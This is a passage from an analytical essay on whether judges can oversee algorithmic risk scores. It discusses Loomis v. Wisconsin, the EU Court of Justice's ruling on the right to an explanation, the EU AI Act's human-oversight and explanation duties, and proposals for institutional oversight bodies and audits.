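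Manchanda and colleagues treat these cases as noise because they obscure each magistrate's usual rule. But human oversight could help most in some of them. A risk score would count the missed court date against the defendant, and an explanation would accurately show this. Only someone who knew about the custody could tell that the date should not count.

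## Whether the law can rely on judges to oversee algorithms

Courts and legislatures have mostly allowed risk scores on the condition that a judge makes the final decision. This works as a safeguard only if judges can tell which scores to reject. Wisconsin tries to help them by attaching written warnings to the scores. The European Union will require the makers of many algorithms used in courts to design them for human oversight.

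### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge gave this as one of several reasons for refusing probation. On appeal, Loomis argued, among other things, that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret.

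The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, even though he could not see how COMPAS weighed them. Judges who consider the score must give other reasons that support the sentence. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may use it to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

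The court also required a set of written warnings in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score:

- The company keeps secret how COMPAS weighs the facts and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
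- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The developer designed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings are worth knowing, but they are the same for every defendant. Suppose two men have the same high score, one of them only because a clerk entered somebody else's conviction. The judge might sensibly give both scores less weight after reading the same five warnings in each file, but the warnings do not help identify the wrong score. Overrides reduce mistakes only if judges make enough of them in the right cases, and general warnings do not help judges choose those cases.

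The warning about minority offenders singles out some defendants but doesn't give the size of the bias. A judge who wanted to correct for it would have to guess how much to take off the score. Local figures would help more, such as the share of high-scoring Wisconsin offenders who reoffend. Those figures did not exist, so the court could not demand them, but it could have barred the scores until somebody produced them.

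The court relied instead on the judge's discretion, and partly on the judge's own account of it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, notes that the trial judge had said other factors independently supported the score. The court therefore concluded that the score had not determined the outcome. That may be true, but judges are not very reliable at reporting what influences them, and an appeal court has little other evidence.

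Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, even though they had briefs to read and months to consider a single case. Trial judges have neither, and five sentences in a report seem unlikely to make up for that.

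### What companies must explain in Europe

European data protection law gives the person who was scored, rather than a judge, a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, gives the fullest account of this right in its ruling *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the information CK received even suggested that her credit was good. CK won a ruling that the explanation was insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

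The Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert said it would contain CK's data, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

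The Court of Justice said that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The company cannot refuse on the ground that the calculation is complicated. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. Eight American judges mistook this type of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, for facts about the defendant. CK would be less likely to make that mistake because she knows her own history, so such an explanation may be useful to the person it describes even if it confuses a judge.

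The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. If the company calculated CK's score differently from the way it described to her, it must explain the difference, and a plausible story about equal weighting would not be enough.

The ruling also treats secrecy quite differently from Loomis. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

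This lets someone outside the company examine the formula, but judges may still not understand it. The Austrian court needed an expert even to list what CK should receive.

The ruling also has limited reach in criminal courts. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, conclude that the right would cover only "robot judges" in the courts, and nearly all current systems assist judges instead of replacing them.

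That boundary may be slightly less firm. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. A litigant might argue that the same applies to a score that a judge almost always follows. But in the studies of court records, judges often departed from scores, and criminal cases mostly fall under a separate EU directive.

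### What the AI Act will require of an overseer

The EU's AI Act covers even systems that only assist a judge, if it classes them as high-risk. *Article 14*, as currently worded on the European Commission's page, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares what the overseer must be able to do with the evidence on judges, most of which is American.

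| The overseer must be able to | What the evidence suggests about judges |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Many judges misunderstand their tools, and one judge sees too few cases to notice most malfunctions |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Many judges are already wary, but this does not show them which scores are wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly, using any tools available for this | Juvenile court judges and probation staff took "low risk" to mean anything from 0% to 50% |
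| Disregard or override the output | Judges do so often, but in the mid-Atlantic city most of them did worse than the algorithm |
| Intervene or stop the system | A judge can ignore a score but usually cannot withdraw the tool from the court |

Article 14 requires overseers to be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A court could therefore give its judges a manual and an override button and believe it had complied.

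*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. The Pennsylvania sentencing tool might well have passed a checklist, since judges were free to ignore the tool and the state had planned training, even though some judges did not know the tool existed.

A more informative experiment would plant errors in some case files and count how often judges override wrong recommendations and right ones. A regulator would then have to decide what result counts as effective oversight, which Article 14 does not settle. Judges who override wrong advice twice as often as right advice can partly tell the two apart, but they may still create more mistakes than they correct if most of the advice is right.

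### Which court systems are high-risk, and from when

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page of examples includes AI systems that estimate the risk of reoffending for criminal courts. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but the exemption doesn't cover these reoffending systems because they profile people.

Under the EU AI Act, AI systems used in courts are high-risk if they help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. *Recital 61* cites possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. The European Commission counts software that drafts judgments as high-risk, along with software that analyzes the facts of a case to select precedents and suggest how they apply. It excludes transcription of hearings, the assignment of cases by workload, and ordinary keyword searches.

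One of the exempt systems compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions that the draft doesn't address, without suggesting answers. The judge therefore has to commit to a view before seeing what the software found. This design did fairly well in some of the experiments on other decisions. The exemption gives developers a reason to build more systems of this kind.

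These examples show how the European Commission reads the law, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It is also unclear whether a fixed table of points like the PSA would count as AI, since the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. If it does not, these duties would not cover the simplest scores, which judges also misunderstand.

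None of the duties in Article 14 apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for these court systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A court that installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

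The Act also gives people affected by a decision the right to ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, though other laws may restrict it.

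This right's starting date is less certain. It falls under the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, which Article 113 preserves. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't take effect until December 2027. On the most natural reading, a defendant can do little with it before then, although a court might disagree.

Article 86 also requires an explanation of the score's role, which judges may find hard to give because they have to know how much the score mattered. The Wisconsin judge usually agreed with the PSA even without seeing it, so a sincere judge who followed the score often could not say whether it had changed the decision.

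### The argument that people cannot do what the policies ask

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies rely on abilities people have not shown. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

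An agency can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm produces. The restrictions also don't apply to risk scores in court, where a judge already makes the decision.

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores at sentencing partly because trial judges could decide how much weight to give them. This safeguard depends on judges using their discretion well, but Green cites evidence that people are bad at judging which algorithmic advice to follow. For example, London police overestimated the accuracy of matches from a facial recognition system by a factor of three. Judges in several American jurisdictions had the opposite problem, overriding recommendations to release and detaining more people than the tool advised.

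The policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but Green finds that it generally means the overseer understands the algorithm, has the power to disagree with it, and considers all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Judges already have the power to disagree, though many use it badly, and the other two conditions are hard to meet.

Green also concludes that the policies can do harm. If a legislature believes that judges will catch a tool's errors, it may allow a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be in control. In its manual for COMPAS, for instance, Northpointe acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it. This advice is sensible, but it leaves staff responsible for finding the mistakes.

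However, much of the evidence for this argument comes from experiments in which people had no information that the algorithm lacked, whereas a judge may know why a defendant missed court. The field evidence is mixed. Green mentions a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm. So some people can oversee algorithms well, and it may be possible to learn from them.

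Another reply is that judges are valuable for reasons besides accuracy. A judge can hear the defendant, give reasons and take responsibility, and many people would want this even if it led to a few more mistakes. Green accepts much of this and does not propose that algorithms decide alone. But none of this is a reason to expect judges to catch a bad algorithm, so a legislature that keeps them in charge for fairness still needs another way to find the algorithm's errors.

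The evidence also suggests that police who trust a system too much should question it more, while judges who override good advice should perhaps question it less. Telling people to be careful could make either group's decisions worse. I think Green is right that a general duty of human oversight is poor protection, but the evidence doesn't show that people cannot oversee algorithms.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. This proposal should itself be backed by evidence that public reviewers reject bad algorithms more readily than good ones. They might not, because an agency that wants a tool may be good at arguing for it.

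### What an oversight body could do

In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers whether courts could meet the AI Act's requirements by making the judges who use a system responsible for overseeing it. The Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks examines judges' skills, motivations, biases and professional duties, and concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone. Banks would still involve judges in oversight, but in a different way.

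*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because judges may not fully control the systems they use. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that would combine work on system design with human review.

One argument for such bodies is that they can examine many more cases than a single judge sees. Suppose a score is meant to indicate a 10% chance of a new arrest, but the true rate for one group of defendants is 15%. A judge who releases 40 people from this group in a year will see about 6 new arrests instead of 4. Even if the true rate were 10%, the judge would see 6 or more about one year in five, so the extra arrests would be weak evidence that the score is wrong. A body with records on 4,000 such people would see about 600 new arrests instead of 400, and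 chance would rarely move the total by more than 40.

An oversight body can estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. It can also change one fact in thousands of files and rerun the algorithm, or examine a secret formula under a promise of confidentiality. It could order a trial like the one in Wisconsin. If a tool fails, the body can recommend that every court stop using it, while a judge can only ignore it case by case.

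Some local governments already do a little of this oversight themselves. Multnomah County left the PSA's violence flag off its reports, which protected defendants throughout the county, including those whose judges would never have questioned the flag.

But an oversight body would not know that a particular defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, or that a victim is afraid. It makes sense for the body to evaluate the tool, leaving the judge to consider the facts of each case. The judge would then need to know what the tool leaves out and which entries matter, but would not have to assess the quality of the algorithm.

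Under this arrangement, official approval might make judges trust a score more than they should in an unusual case. A body that tracked each judge's overrides could also put pressure on judges to follow the tool, which would threaten their independence. The body could reduce this risk by publishing results for the whole court and giving individual figures only to the judge concerned.

It is not clear who would run such bodies in Europe. The 2026 amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of certain systems built on general-purpose models, but left systems for the administration of justice with national authorities. Those authorities may have engineers but little experience of courts, and the courts have few engineers.

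### Explanations for the defendant

An explanation that does little for a judge may still help the defendant. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that helping the defendant is the main purpose of the rights to explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act. These rights are meant to let people contest a decision, and it is hard to contest a score without knowing where it came from.

Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish several reasons for valuing a litigant's right to respond. On a utilitarian view, the right matters because it corrects errors. Other theories hold that people deserve a chance to respond even if it changes nothing, because a court should treat them as rational individuals or as members of a community. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that the "relational" view, which emphasizes membership of a community, could protect litigants best because it considers whether people can use the right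 in practice.

The argument from error correction fits what judges seem to find difficult. A judge looking at a list of factors has no obvious reason to doubt any of them, while the defendant knows which ones are wrong and has a strong incentive to say so. For example, if an explanation shows that a missed court date raised the score, the defendant's lawyer can explain why the defendant missed it, and the judge can check.

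Different objections require different information, and a feature attribution or counterfactual covers only some of them.

| Objection | What the defendant needs | Who can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| The conviction belongs to someone else | The entries behind the score | The judge, from court records |
| The missed date had a good excuse | The effect of that date on the recommendation | The judge, after hearing the lawyers |
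| The tool overrates a whole group | Error rates for that group | An expert or an oversight body |
| The judge gave the score too much weight | The judge's account of its role | An appeal court, if the account is accurate |

This is roughly the choice between what Metikoš and van Domselaar call specific and general explanations. Their example is ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria that can predict case outcomes. Its explanations cover how it works in general but not how it arrived at a particular prediction. A litigant could use them to question the whole system, but not to show that it had analysed a particular case incorrectly.

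Their other example, INACIA, is a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether a case has legal merit and gives specific reasons. These reasons are easier to challenge, but they may not be what produced the result. If they are not, the explanation could be worse than none, because the litigant might spend the whole hearing rebutting something that had no effect on the result. CK faced a similar problem when the credit company's explanation did not fit its decision.

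Explanations can also help appeal courts. If the file shows which entries produced a high score, and not just the score itself, an appeal court can see whether the judge relied on a mistaken entry. The European Convention on Human Rights already requires judges to give reasons and to disclose relevant material they hold, though Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on how these duties apply to AI in court.

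All this depends on someone making the objection, and many defendants have no lawyer at the first hearing. A right to an explanation is of little use to someone who spends weeks in jail before receiving it. An explanation would help most if the defense received it before the hearing, with enough time to check it.

### The interpreter's trap

The main objection to explanations is that they turn an uncertain score into a justification, a problem sometimes called the interpreter's trap. A score of 6 on the PSA's new-arrest scale is recognizably a statistical estimate. An explanation turns it into a list of facts about the defendant, such as a pending charge, two missed court dates and a prior jail sentence. A judge can copy this list into a ruling, where it reads like reasons for detention.

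Each fact on the list is true, and the explanation may be perfectly faithful to the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the defendant will be arrested again. In Multnomah County, 32.4% of released defendants with that score had a new arrest. If 100 defendants had exactly the same facts and the same risk, the roughly 32 who were arrested again would have the same explanation as the 68 or so who were not.

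Explanations could help to hide a judge's real reasons, which would weaken the case for using them to contest decisions. An appeal court may be more willing to overturn a ruling that gives only "the score was high" as its reason than one that lists three accurate facts, even if the judge made up their mind for other reasons.

Nobody has shown that judges given explanations write more convincing rulings for equally bad decisions, though there is indirect evidence for this. Judges in Esthappan's interviews cited scores selectively. Written rationales also made people screening innovation proposals follow an AI's subjective advice more often, without improving their decisions. Researchers could test the idea fairly easily by having judges write rulings with and without access to explanations and asking other judges to review them.

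This criticism seems most serious when only the judge sees the explanation. If the defense also has the list of factors, its lawyer can dispute an entry or point out that most people with this record are not arrested again. Printing the rearrest rate next to the factors would make the second argument easier. A court could also require judges to explain why the facts justify detention in this case, so that copying the list would not be enough. Some judges would probably write a standard paragraph instead, so their explanations would need checking too.

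### Simpler models, training and audits

Courts can also deal with opacity by using only models that people can read. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether this is worth a loss of accuracy, but for risk scores the loss may be small, since more complex models have no clear advantage in predicting crime. If the score is calculated from a published table of points, there is also no need for a separate explanation that could misdescribe how the model works.

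A simple model does not ensure that judges will understand the score, as their misreadings of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) show. It probably helps defense lawyers and researchers more, since they have the time and motive to go through the points. Language models that draft judgments have no equally simple substitute, so a court would have to limit what it uses them for.

Training led judges in Pakistan to choose more suitable tasks for JudgeGPT, but the experiment did not test whether training helps judges spot a wrong forecast. Lessons on which outside facts deserve weight seem more promising for that purpose than lessons on the mathematics of the score.

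The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act relaxed its general training rule. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support its development. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on businesses, especially small ones, and arguing that one solution does not suit every organization. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, and it is more important for courts.

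Outside audits have the best record of finding problems that judges miss. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the Loomis ruling cited the news organization's investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica had compared scores with later arrests for thousands of people in Florida, which no sentencing judge could have done from the bench. Validation studies have also found flags that predict violence only weakly and factors that predict little in a particular county.

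Audits can find problems but do not fix them, however, and there is little direct evidence that they lead to better decisions. They are also slow. The Wisconsin trial of the PSA enrolled cases for 30 months, and the researchers then had to wait to see what the defendants did. A court that updated its tool every year might never have current results. It could at least set a date after which judges stop receiving the scores unless somebody has validated them locally. The Loomis court knew that nobody had completed a validation study of COMPAS in Wisconsin, but it let judges keep using the scores with a note saying so.
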